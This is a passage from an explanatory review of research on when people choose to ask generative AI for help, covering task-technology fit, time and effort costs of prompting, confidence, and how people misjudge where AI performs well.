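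This prediction is still fragile. A chatbot can also plan work step by step, so we could reasonably rate it high on structuring the process, and it would then fit decision tasks best. If we instead counted its help with writing messages as communication support, it would fit judgment tasks best. The simple task also scores badly because members of a group need to talk to each other about it, which hardly applies to one person adding up a bill. Zigurs and Buckland's theory, like the 1995 model, is mainly about performance.

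Hümmer and colleagues rank information search, summarising and drafting code as strong matches for generative AI, but think it may undermine tasks that require formal proof or "deep transfer", which usually means applying what one has learned to a very different problem. Formal proof is an awkward example because it is about as well structured as a task can be. If AI fits formal proof badly, some difficult, well-structured tasks have poor fit, and structure alone can't put them at the top of the ranking.

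If people believe that AI fits difficult, well-structured tasks best and act on that belief, their use of AI will peak on those tasks and follow an inverted U, even if the belief is wrong. The stronger conclusion, that people use AI where it helps them most, also requires the belief to be correct.

### Measuring fit separately from use

The explanation also risks being circular. If our only evidence that AI fits difficult tasks is that people use it for them, then fit can't explain why they use it. Whichever kind of problem people used AI for most in a wave of the survey, we could say that AI fitted it best. The proposition is also limited to difficult, well-structured tasks "with favorable task-technology fit", so if people avoided AI on a difficult, well-structured task, a defender could always reply that the fit was unfavourable. The closest thing to a measure of fit in the survey is a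 question about how many AI results are correct, and by that measure AI fitted simple problems best.

Fit researchers can reply that fit can be measured without looking at use. *The Impact of Task-Technology Fit in Technology Acceptance and Utilization Models* (Dishaw, Strong and Bandy, 2004) describes three ways to do this. Researchers can ask users how well a tool suits their tasks. They can measure what the task demands and what the tool offers, then calculate how well the two match. Or they can define an ideal set of functions for each type of task in advance, as Zigurs and Buckland did, and check whether the tool has them.

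Asking users how well a technology fits their tasks is the easiest way to measure fit, and it dominates survey research. But Furneaux points out in *Task-technology fit theory*, a literature review, that researchers generally can't use this method until people have used the system. This matters for selective delegation, because someone who has never asked an AI system about a problem in their team can't say from experience how well it would fit.

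Calculating the match doesn't depend on users' opinions of fit. In a simple version, researchers rate how much each task needs some function, such as calculation, and how well each tool supports it. They then estimate the equation

use = *a* + *b* × need + *c* × support + *d* × (need × support)

where *d* represents the effect of fit. A positive *d* means that better support for calculation increases use most on tasks with a lot to calculate. Dishaw and Strong (2005), in *Examining Multiple Dimensions of Task-Technology Fit*, took this approach with 220 business students who could use databases, statistics packages and similar software for a course assignment. They acknowledge that researchers have to specify the tasks and tools for each setting, which makes fit harder to measure than general opinions about usefulness.

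Testing the equation also requires tools that differ in support. If everyone in a study uses the same version of ChatGPT, support is constant, so need × support varies only with need. Researchers then can't tell whether people ask because the AI is good at calculation or because the task involves a lot of it. They could address this by comparing a stronger model with a weaker one.

Another safeguard is to measure fit and use in different people. In *Whose Advice Counts More* (2021), Mesbah, Tauchert and Buxmann had one group listen to a box of sweets being shaken and guess how many were inside. Participants then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert, and could change their guess. The researchers scored how far people moved towards the advice, so someone who guessed 10, was advised 14 and changed to 12 scored 0.5 for moving half the way. A separate group only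 read about the game and rated how well the adviser suited it, so their ratings couldn't be affected by having followed the advice.

People in the first group followed the AI more than the human expert when the advice was close to their own guess, and followed both equally when it was far from it. The experiment used one kind of task and gave people advice they hadn't asked for, so it measured reliance rather than selective delegation. But the design would work well for testing the inverted U. One group could try twenty tasks with and without AI to show where it helps, while another chooses freely when to consult it.

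*Enhancing Programming Task Performance With LLMs* (Etinger and Josipović Deranja, 2025) used the fit framework to study how much AI helped 60 students with the eight queens puzzle, which requires placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The students worked alone for 30 minutes and then with a language model for another 30. Any improvement could be partly due to the extra time, and a single puzzle can't show which tasks AI fits best.

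*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) gives a much broader ranking, covering 156 work tasks by the estimated time people saved. The average saving was 1.9 percent, and the largest savings included 11.8 percent for problem-solving and data analysis. Ten tasks took longer, mainly ones involving physical coordination or customer complaints. The right response to a complaint often depends on earlier dealings between the customer and the firm, so this result is consistent with AI fitting context-dependent tasks less well. Physical coordination poses a different problem, because a chatbot can't move anything even if it has all the relevant information. The ranking doesn't distinguish easy tasks from difficult ones.

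To test the theory, researchers would have to compare a ranking like this with how often people choose AI for the same tasks. Most applications of fit theory to generative AI have not made this comparison. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) comes closer by comparing AI usage with ratings of 35 task features, though the strongest correlation was only 0.17.

### Perceived fit and actual fit

Researchers who apply the theory to generative AI often define fit as the user's opinion of how well a tool suits the task. One example is *From Trait to Behavior* (2026), a study of people who use several AI platforms together, such as ChatGPT to write an image description and DALL·E to produce the image. This definition makes sense for predicting which tools people choose, because people act on their beliefs, but researchers can't use it to judge whether people choose well.

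In *Task AI Fit*, Ozer and Turetken (2026) distinguish perceived fit from actual fit. In their model, people's beliefs about the AI's ability and their own affect how much they trust the AI, and trust affects how much they rely on it. Whether reliance leads to worse decisions depends on the actual fit. They predict that people who overestimate the fit will rely on the AI too much, and that people who underestimate it will dismiss useful guidance. They describe an experiment that could test these hypotheses but report no results.

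The model is about reliance, but the same distinction applies to the decision to ask. Two managers may both avoid consulting AI about reorganising a team because they think it can't help. The first is probably right if the decision depends entirely on an old quarrel that she couldn't easily explain to a chatbot. The second may be mistaken if his main difficulty is comparing the costs of several team layouts, which he could describe in a few lines. A survey of AI use would record the same answer for both.

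Actual fit also changes as models improve. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) reinterprets four earlier studies in terms of fit, including one in which consultants worked with GPT-4. It describes a strong fit for producing ideas and drafts, and a poor fit for a task that required critical judgment the AI could not reliably provide, "at least in 2023". A later model might suit the same task well. The example also comes close to the circularity problem, because fit was assessed in studies whose outcomes were already known.

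The peak may move as models improve. A model that can handle longer calculations might shift it towards harder exercises. An assistant that can read its user's email and notes might fit contextual tasks better, because it has some of the facts that the task statement leaves out. People may not update their beliefs to match these changes, and someone who got a wrong answer in 2023 might keep avoiding a kind of task that newer models do well. Changes in the models could also have contributed to the survey's peak. If ChatGPT got better at difficult problems between April and June 2025, people might have started using it for them without becoming any better at choosing where to use AI.

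## Simple tasks and the cost of asking

To get help from an AI system, a user has to write a prompt, wait for an answer, read it and perhaps check it. For a short sum, this can take longer than working out the answer alone. Psychologists who study cognitive offloading treat the choice as a comparison of benefits and drawbacks. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, reviewed research on everyday examples such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, take from that review the rule that people should use outside help when doing the work in their heads would take more effort.

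### When asking is worth it

An AI system can be wrong, and so can a person working alone, so the rule has to include each one's chance of being right. Someone should ask when

(chance the AI is right × value) − prompting − waiting − checking

is greater than

(chance of being right alone × value) − own effort.

Value is what a right answer is worth to the person. The chance that the AI is right refers to the final answer, after the person has corrected any mistakes they found while checking.

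The following example uses invented numbers, all in minutes. A right answer has a value of 60 in every row, which means the person would spend up to an hour to get it.

| Task | Working alone | Asking AI | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60 − 0.5 = 59.5 | 60 − 1 = 59 | Work alone |
| Difficult and well structured | 0.7 × 60 − 20 = 22 | 0.95 × 60 − 2 − 5 = 50 | Ask |
| Context-dependent | 0.7 × 60 − 20 = 22 | 0.5 × 60 − 12 − 10 = 8 | Work alone |
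| Context-dependent, AI has the files | 0.7 × 60 − 20 = 22 | 0.8 × 60 − 2 − 10 = 36 | Ask |

On the simple task, the person and the AI are both certain to be right. Working alone takes half a minute, and asking the AI takes a minute. On the difficult, well-structured task, the person working alone takes 20 minutes and is right 70 percent of the time. The AI is right 95 percent of the time, and asking it takes 7 minutes, including 5 for checking the answer and 2 for prompting and waiting.

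The context-dependent task is just as hard for the person, but explaining the background to the AI takes 12 minutes, checking takes 10, and the answer is right only half the time. In the last row, the AI can already read the missing files. Prompting then takes 2 minutes and the chance of a right answer rises to 80 percent, so asking becomes the better choice.

The example follows the inverted U only because of the numbers in it, and the rule does not require a peak. If an AI system stayed accurate as tasks got harder, the advantage of asking would keep growing.

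By the same rule, the wrong choice is 28 minutes worse than the right one on the difficult task and 14 minutes worse on the context-dependent one, but only half a minute worse on the simple one. Someone who slightly misjudges how long asking takes could easily choose wrongly on simple tasks and never notice. A little self-doubt can also change the choice, because each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.6 minutes here. A person who expects to get the sum wrong once in a hundred times would do slightly better by asking.

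Many people save time by not checking. The Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study of ChatGPT users in which most people rarely prompted more than once per question. They often copied the question in and accepted the answer. In the invented example, skipping the check on the difficult task saves 5 minutes, which is worth it if accuracy falls by less than about 8 percentage points. Checking a short sum usually means doing it yourself, so asking saves no time if you check the answer.

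### People set too many reminders

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that test a similar rule for memory. In one task, people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but have to remember to take some of them to a different side. They can rely on memory or set a reminder by moving those circles next to the correct side in advance. Each correct circle earns more points if they rely on memory. Someone who remembers 55 percent of the circles, at 10 points each, averages 5.5 points per circle, so a reminder that always works is worth using only if it earns more than 5.5 points per circle.

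People consistently set more reminders than is best for their score. This is partly because they tend to underrate their memories, but in one experiment a group that overrated its memory still set too many. When people earned money for performing well, the bias shrank but didn't disappear. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that people also use reminders to avoid mental effort. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* suggests that people may also favor reminders because they offer a nearly certain result. People typically prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average.

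On simple tasks, an AI system is most like a reminder, because its answers are nearly always right. We should therefore expect people to ask for help with some simple tasks even when asking isn't worth it, either to save effort or to be sure of the answer.

The effort of getting help also matters. Chiu and Gilbert (2023), in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, found that people set fewer reminders when doing so took more physical effort. The difference was largest when people had a medium amount to remember, which the researchers had not predicted. Gilbert (2024), in *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making*, reproduced this result with a computer model that balances the value of remembering against the burdens of using memory and of setting reminders. Presumably people with little to remember don't need a reminder and people with a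 lot will put up with the extra effort, so effort mostly affects people between these extremes. If the same is true of AI, making it quicker to consult will increase use most for tasks where the choice to ask is close, which may include many simple ones.

### How often people ask about simple tasks

Yu and colleagues examined this choice in three preregistered studies, filing their plans before they collected the data. The 2,691 participants were adults in the United States, paid to take part through the website Prolific. The researchers wrote 12 pairs of tasks, each with an easy version and a harder one. The tasks included naming one Olympic medallist or five, adding 27 and 56 or a longer list of numbers, and summarising a story of 50 or 200 words. Even the harder versions took less than five minutes.

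Yu and colleagues had 498 people each do four tasks with an optional chatbot below the answer box. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers counted someone as using AI on a task if that person sent at least one prompt. People in a separate group read the tasks without doing them and said whether they would prefer to work alone or with AI.

| Version of the task | Would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
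|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

AI use was 19 percentage points higher on the harder versions. The tasks in each pair are of the same kind and differ mainly in the amount of work, so this is good evidence for the first part of the claim, that people use AI less on simple tasks than on difficult ones. It is much stronger evidence than the German survey.

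Still, 38 percent is a lot for tasks this easy. For five of the tasks, an average of only 2.3 percent of people wanted AI, but between 21 and 54 percent used it when they did them. The highest rate was for finding another word for "enjoy". More than a fifth asked what day it will be in two days if today is Monday, and 27 + 56 was also among the five. In the German survey, almost nobody said they would ask ChatGPT for an easy percentage. If people in general say they'd rather do such tasks alone and then ask anyway, surveys of intentions will underestimate how often people use AI for simple tasks.

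Yu and colleagues interpret the difference between the two columns as people underestimating how much they use AI. That goes a little beyond the data, because they compared different people, and stating a preference is not the same as predicting use. The chatbot was also already open, and someone might type a question into a box on the screen but not bother to open ChatGPT at home to ask it.

Across their four tasks, 17.5 percent of people used AI every time and 20.7 percent never did. The researchers assigned difficulty at random, so some of these people may have received mostly hard or mostly easy tasks. Among the rest, more people favoured AI for the harder versions than for the easy ones. People with a better opinion of AI used it more, but how much people enjoy thinking, as measured by a questionnaire, made no significant difference.

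Effort also seems to affect which emails people want AI to draft. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 email scenarios that varied in effort, urgency, the sender's importance and whether the email was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each compared 15 pairs and chose the email they would rather have AI draft. The more effort an email took to write, the more people wanted help with it (a correlation of 0.60), while the correlation with urgency was about zero. About 13 percent of the reasons people gave were that the task was too simple to need AI, such as a yes-or-no reply.

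When asked directly, the same people ranked urgency as the most important factor. Lai and colleagues call this a complete reversal of people's real preferences, but the average ranks were close, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. The correlation of zero is also imprecise because it is based on only 16 scenarios. The finding about effort is more secure and agrees with the difference between easy and harder tasks. But choosing between two emails doesn't show whether someone would ask for help with either one.

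### Time expected and time saved

Yu and colleagues tested whether asking AI saved time by randomly assigning 1,001 people to do four tasks each, either alone or with AI. Those with AI had to send at least one prompt per task. Random assignment matters because people who find a task hard may be more likely to choose AI, which would make AI look slow. Another 600 people only made predictions, and some predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. After removing wrong and careless answers, the researchers compared the predictions with the actual times and with people's ratings of effort on a seven-point scale.

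| | Predicted time | Actual time | Predicted effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| With AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Saving from AI | 55.7 s | 7.5 s | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, which wasn't statistically significant. They predicted well how long they would take on their own, but expected the AI-assisted tasks to take half as long as they actually took. (One inequality in the paper is reversed, implying that people overestimated the time with AI, but the reported averages show that they underestimated it.) The error was specific to AI. When asked about help from another, highly intelligent participant, people expected to save only about 11 seconds.

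By contrast, people correctly predicted how little effort the tasks would take with AI but overestimated the effort of working alone.

People took longer on easy tasks with AI (70.2 seconds) than without it (60.2 seconds). Since AI saved 7.5 seconds overall and the mix of easy and harder tasks was roughly even, it must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones. The same team's companion study of 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used similar tasks and found that AI saved 26 seconds on harder ones and made no significant difference on easy ones.

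When using AI, people spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing prompts and 37.6 seconds reading the answer and finishing the task. Together, these account for the whole 86 seconds, so generating the answer must have taken very little time. In the companion study, it took 2.89 seconds. People who copied and pasted the instructions took an average of 66 seconds, compared with 102 seconds for those who wrote their own prompts, but the companion study found no time savings from copying.

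Waiting can matter much more with agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares the price of running agents with the value of the time users spend waiting. Waiting made up about 58 to 98 percent of the combined cost, assuming users did nothing else in the meantime. An agent would therefore be a poor tool for 27 + 56, even if prompting it took no longer than prompting a chatbot.

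AI clearly changed how long people took on about half of the tasks. These are the largest differences that Yu and colleagues report.

| Task | Version | Effect of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Review a water bottle in five sentences | Harder | 89 s faster |
| Rewrite a long, rambling text | Harder | 81 s faster |
| Find five other words for "enjoy" | Harder | 57 s faster |
| Summarise a 200-word story | Harder | 37 s faster |
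| Add seven numbers | Harder | 31 s faster |
| Summarise a 50-word story | Easy | 23 s faster |
| Justify a choice in a trolley problem with ten people on the track | Harder | 22 s slower |
| Name an Olympic medallist | Easy | 31 s slower |
| Name the colour that white and black make | Easy | 35 s slower |
| Name the colour that six colours make | Harder | 41 s slower |

Difficulty doesn't fully explain these differences. Mixing six colours is harder than mixing two, but AI slowed people down on both. Most of the tasks where AI saved time involve producing or processing a lot of text or numbers, while several of those where it lost time have an answer of only a word or two. Comparing the length of the work with the length of the prompt and the answer might better predict when AI saves time. By that standard, some difficult questions with short answers will be poor candidates for AI, as long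 as people can answer them on their own.

A logic exercise in the companion study shows how reading AI's answers can take up the time people expect to save. People had to construct an argument with the same form as an example about rain and rainbows. They expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it. GPT-4o often gave long answers in formal notation, and one person called its reply "a bit abstruse" and asked for simpler terms. The exercise is well structured, since the form of the argument determines whether an answer is right, but even a correct answer can take a long time to use if the person struggles to understand it.

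### Is it a mistake to ask?

Yu and colleagues describe much of this AI use as inefficient, meaning that it saved neither time nor effort. The evidence for easy tasks supports the claim about time, but the results on effort depend on the study. When people were free to choose, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). People randomly assigned to use AI reported clearly less effort than those assigned to work without it (1.74 against 2.36).

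People who find a task hard are more likely to ask for help, so random assignment is the better guide to how AI affects effort. Under random assignment, AI significantly reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks, so at least five of those must have been easy versions. Someone may prefer to spend ten extra seconds to avoid thinking. In the decision rule, effort can be a burden beyond the time it takes, but the experiments don't measure how much time people would give up to avoid it.

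Expected savings can't fully explain people's choices either. The researchers' estimates imply that people expected an easy task to take roughly 70 seconds alone and 30 with AI. By the decision rule, most of them should have wanted AI, but only 20 percent did. They may have cared about things other than time and effort. In a later study by the same team, some people said they didn't trust AI or wanted to use their own brains, and one felt that using AI was like cheating. Such reasons count as costs of asking, although they are hard to express in minutes.

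Experiments with tasks under five minutes can't show whether people misjudge how much time AI saves on longer work. The best-known evidence comes from programming. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 percent slower in early 2025, although the developers had expected to be faster. METR began a follow-up in August 2025, but it considers the results unreliable because more developers refused to take part rather than work without AI.

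METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The earlier slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The refusals suggest that some programmers no longer decide task by task whether to use AI, which may be reasonable if it now helps with most of their work.

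People's estimates of how much AI helps them deserve some caution. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, report that a third of American workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. In a METR survey (2026), people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew of earlier gaps between how much people thought AI had helped and how much it actually had.

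### Habit and earlier use

In a study of 592 people, Yu and colleagues tested whether people learn from experience that asking AI about easy tasks doesn't save time. Some had to do two tasks with AI, some had to do two alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then received two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5 percent of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone.

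The people who started alone used AI about as often as the control group, so the difference came from using AI first. Whether the first tasks were easy or hard didn't matter. People who had used AI were also less convinced that working alone was faster, though people in general still thought so. Those who chose AI for the final tasks took about 7 seconds longer than those who didn't.

Yu and colleagues suggest that this could be the start of a feedback loop, in which using AI makes people overrate the time it saves and so use it more. But people made the choice right after the first tasks, and being told to use the chatbot may have made it seem like the expected method. One person wrote, "I used AI because it was there." We can't tell from a single session whether the effect lasts until the next day.

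Earlier experiments found similar effects without AI. Gilbert and colleagues describe a study in which people first had to use either reminders or memory alone, and tended to stay with the same method once they could choose. In a 2016 study covered by Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading*, Storm, Stone and Benjamin had some people answer hard trivia questions using Google and others from memory. Everyone then answered easier questions and could use Google if they wanted. According to *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*, those who had already used Google were more likely to use it again, and 30 percent of them didn't try to answer a single easy question from memory.

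Some people also describe their AI use as a habit. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter agreed that they were dependent on AI, and they used it more often than the rest. Participants associated dependence with constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing over work. The survey didn't measure how often they used AI for easy tasks, but constant use would tend to weaken selective delegation, because someone who opens a chatbot before considering how hard a task is has no reason to leave out the simple ones.

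### When people don't have to ask

All three studies by Yu and colleagues used a chat window, where people have to write or copy a prompt. AI features in other software can remove much of that work. If a suggestion appears automatically and takes ten seconds to read, the value of using AI on the simple task in the invented example rises from 59 to about 59.8, just above the 59.5 for working alone. The left-hand side of the inverted U could then flatten or disappear, even if the AI became no more accurate.

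Software companies have made such features hard to miss. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, collected 90 examples from 53 programs and apps that had previously worked without generative AI. In the note-taking program Notion, selecting a word opened a toolbar with the AI buttons closest to the cursor. WhatsApp's search bar, which people used to find contacts and messages, also led to Meta's AI assistant. The examples were gathered to show design strategies and include no usage figures, so they can't show how often people accept the help.

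Two small studies give some evidence of how the other costs change when people don't have to ask. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study of an AI assistant in a code editor, programmers needed less time to interpret unprompted suggestions than answers they had requested. The unprompted suggestions were more often code that people could apply immediately, while people tended to ask for information. The difference may therefore come from the kind of help rather than from not having to ask.

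*Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) reports that writers found it easier to discard suggestions when they had put no effort into prompting. However, one writer who liked suggestions about phrasing felt that unrequested ideas were like an invasion of "my territory". For that person, reading the ideas was a burden even though they hadn't asked for them.

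## Difficult tasks, self-confidence and beliefs about the AI

The two chances of being right in the decision rule for asking correspond to two judgments: "can I do this?" and "can it do this?" If effort, prompting, waiting and checking stay the same, the benefit of asking depends on

(chance the AI is right − chance of being right alone) × value.

A harder task usually makes people less sure of themselves, which gives them a reason to ask the AI for help. It may also make them less sure of the AI, which would discourage them from asking. As long as self-confidence falls faster than confidence in the AI, people should ask more as tasks get harder.

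In early 2024, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked 200 American adults to plan four imaginary events, such as a work retreat and a dinner party (*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 2025). Before each one, participants rated their confidence in planning it themselves and in the AI's help. They could then press a button to get advice from GPT-4, and they did so for 81 percent of the events. In all, 126 participants asked every time and 16 never asked.

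The odds of asking were about five times higher when confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, and about five times lower when self-confidence was one standard deviation higher. For someone with an 80 percent chance of asking, that would mean a rise to about 95 percent or a fall to about 44 percent. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't control how confident people felt. The researchers wrote the prompts, so asking took only a couple of clicks, which probably helps explain the 81 percent.

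People who often used AI in daily life were no more likely to ask it for help than other participants. Some said they had never thought of using AI to plan an event. People may therefore not ask for help with some kinds of task because it doesn't occur to them, without having judged either themselves or the AI.

Colombatto and colleagues didn't vary the difficulty of the events, so we need other experiments to see how difficulty affects each judgment.

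### Taking advice on hard tasks

The best-known result on how task difficulty affects people's use of advice is unreliable. In *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), a working paper later published in a journal (2007), Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported two studies of people taking advice from other people on tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph. People relied too much on advice for hard tasks and too little for easy ones, whether they received it automatically or had to seek it, so the result seemed to apply to asking for advice as well as relying on it.

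Many Co-Authors' web page *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* describes where the paper's data came from and includes a statement by Moore, last updated in November 2024. Moore believes that Gino collected, entered and analysed the data, and says he never had access to the raw data. He adds that a replication did not confirm the results and that he is unsure what to think about the paper's claims. We therefore shouldn't base any conclusion on the paper.

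*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) provides better evidence from three preregistered experiments with about 1,500 people. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, received advice and could then change their guess. The photographs showed between 15 and 5,000 people, and each easy picture was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. The researchers told participants that the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments the advice was always the true number, so only the label differed. The researchers scored how far people moved towards the advice, as in the experiment with the box of sweets.

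In the first experiment, people moved further towards the advice on hard pictures, by about 13 percentage points when it came from the crowd and 17 when it came from the algorithm. Most of the effect of difficulty therefore came from people wanting more help from either source. When the researchers accounted for people's confidence in their first guess and other factors, the effect for crowd advice fell from 13 points to 8. This is what we would expect if lower self-confidence is part of the reason people take advice on hard tasks.

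The extra reliance on algorithms for hard pictures was about 4 points in all three experiments. In the third, half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice 11 points less weight when it came from the crowd and about 14 points less when it came from the algorithm. The coding described in the paper implies that these differences apply to the easy pictures and almost vanish on the hard ones. If so, people were worst at spotting bad advice on the hard pictures, where they relied on advice most.

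These results predate chatbots. The advice was merely labelled as coming from an algorithm, and everyone received it without asking. Bogert and colleagues also mention two earlier studies whose results conflict with theirs. One found that difficulty didn't affect people's preference for algorithms, and the other found that people relied on algorithms less as tasks got harder.

In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) studied suggestions from a working AI system. Participants had up to ten minutes to search a map of 2,000 social-media posts for signs of an epidemic in an invented city. About 36 percent of the posts mentioned illness in the easy version, and 9 percent did in the hard version. After a person had tagged three posts, the AI began suggesting others that might be relevant. Of the 392 people in the analysis, 307 received suggestions.

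People used the AI's suggestions 57 percent of the time in the hard version and 50 percent in the easy one, a small but statistically significant difference, even though the AI was less accurate in the hard version. They also said they trusted it slightly less in that version, so greater trust can't explain why they used it more.

Ha and colleagues see signs of overreliance here, because about 3 percent of the suggestions that people accepted in the hard version were irrelevant, compared with 1.5 percent in the easy one. But both figures are low, and using the suggestions more in the hard version may have been sensible. Someone opening posts at random would find a relevant one about every third try in the easy version but only every eleventh in the hard one, so even less accurate suggestions can be a bigger improvement over random choice in the hard version.

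Both experiments suggest that people rely on help more when they are less able to manage alone. These results mostly apply to ordinary members of the public. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them tested novices. Experts may stay confident on tasks that would make a novice ask for help, so any increase in their requests for help might start at a higher level of difficulty.

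### Judging AI by what people find hard

People can usually tell whether a task would be hard for a person, but different tasks may be hard for AI systems. A system may fail at something most people find easy and succeed at something most people find hard, which researchers call a "jagged frontier". For example, ChatGPT passed a business-school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

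Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI's performance on a task by how hard the task is for humans. They gave adults 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. They also gave each problem to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023, and it got 82 percent right. Then 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance on some of the problems, and another 222 predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person. Participants earned money for accurate predictions.

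The table shows how the chance of success changed when a problem was one percentage point more difficult.

| | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen person | −0.65 points | −1 point, by definition |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.32 points | About −0.1 points, not clearly different from zero |

People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find hard, but its accuracy hardly depended on human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux call this mistake human projection.

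Projection made people underestimate how much more useful ChatGPT became on hard problems, but they still expected it to become more useful. Suppose 10 percent of adults get one problem wrong and 60 percent get another wrong. People would expect another person's chance of success to be about 33 points lower on the harder problem, and ChatGPT's to be 16 points lower. They would therefore expect ChatGPT's advantage to grow by about 17 points, when it actually grew by about 45. If people judge themselves roughly as they judge others, they would still ask for help more often as problems get harder, but projection would make the increase smaller than it should be.

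Projection also affects what people learn from a single answer. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI would solve 99 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while a weak AI would solve 90 percent of easy problems and 20 percent of hard ones.

| What the person sees | Chance that the AI is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
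| It fails an easy problem | 9% |
| It fails a hard problem | 33% |
| It solves an easy problem | 52% |
| It solves a hard problem | 75% |

A failure on an easy problem counts most against an AI, because a weak AI would be ten times as likely as a strong one to fail it. This reasoning works well for a student, but it is wrong if an AI fails about a fifth of all problems regardless of how hard people find them. The participants reasoned this way about ChatGPT, and their opinion of it fell most after failures on easy problems and rose most after successes on hard ones.

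Other experiments had similar results. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to detect people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone who was easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more.

Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all equally useless, but some were stranger. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice about baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 percent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other parents. Dewey usually gave useful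 answers, so a few odd mistakes may have discouraged parents from using a good source of advice.

### Can people learn where AI is better?

If people believe that one general ability determines success on every task, they should find it hard to delegate selectively. After seeing an AI beat humans on hard problems, they would conclude that it is better on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who reasons this way ends up using AI for both kinds of problem or for neither, even when using it only for the hard ones would be best.

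They tested this prediction with 117 people, who chose whether a human or an AI should attempt each of 60 problems and saw whether the answer was right. Blue problems were easy for humans, who got 78 percent of them right, and green problems were hard, with 23 percent right. The AI got 66 percent right on both. The best strategy was therefore to give the blue problems to a human and the green ones to the AI.

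At the end, people chose who should do ten more problems of each colour. The result depended on how the researchers presented the AI.

| Final choice | AI with a name and human-like typing | AI presented as a "black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI only for the hard problems (best) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for both kinds | 34% | 15% |

More than half of each group learned to delegate selectively, so projection doesn't make this impossible. But participants had unusually good conditions for learning, including coloured labels and immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. Outside the laboratory, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a probability problem may never find out whether the answer was right. The human-like presentation also matters because most chatbots have names and answer conversationally.

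The accuracy figures from these experiments are out of date, because current models are far better at mathematics than ChatGPT 3.5. But people could still make the same mistake in their reasoning. If a new model gets almost every school problem right, anyone who expects it to struggle on the hardest ones will underestimate its advantage there even more.

### Errors on easy tasks and willingness to pay

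Projection seems to imply that people will avoid an AI that fails on easy tasks more than one that fails on hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and found no significant difference.

Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams made of boxes and arrows. The simplest had three boxes in a line, and the most complex had seven with a fork or similar feature. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then offered each person the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

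People stated the most they would pay for each attempt. The researchers then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what they think an attempt is worth, since bidding less risks missing a worthwhile attempt and bidding more risks overpaying. Someone who cares only about average winnings and expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid $0.25.

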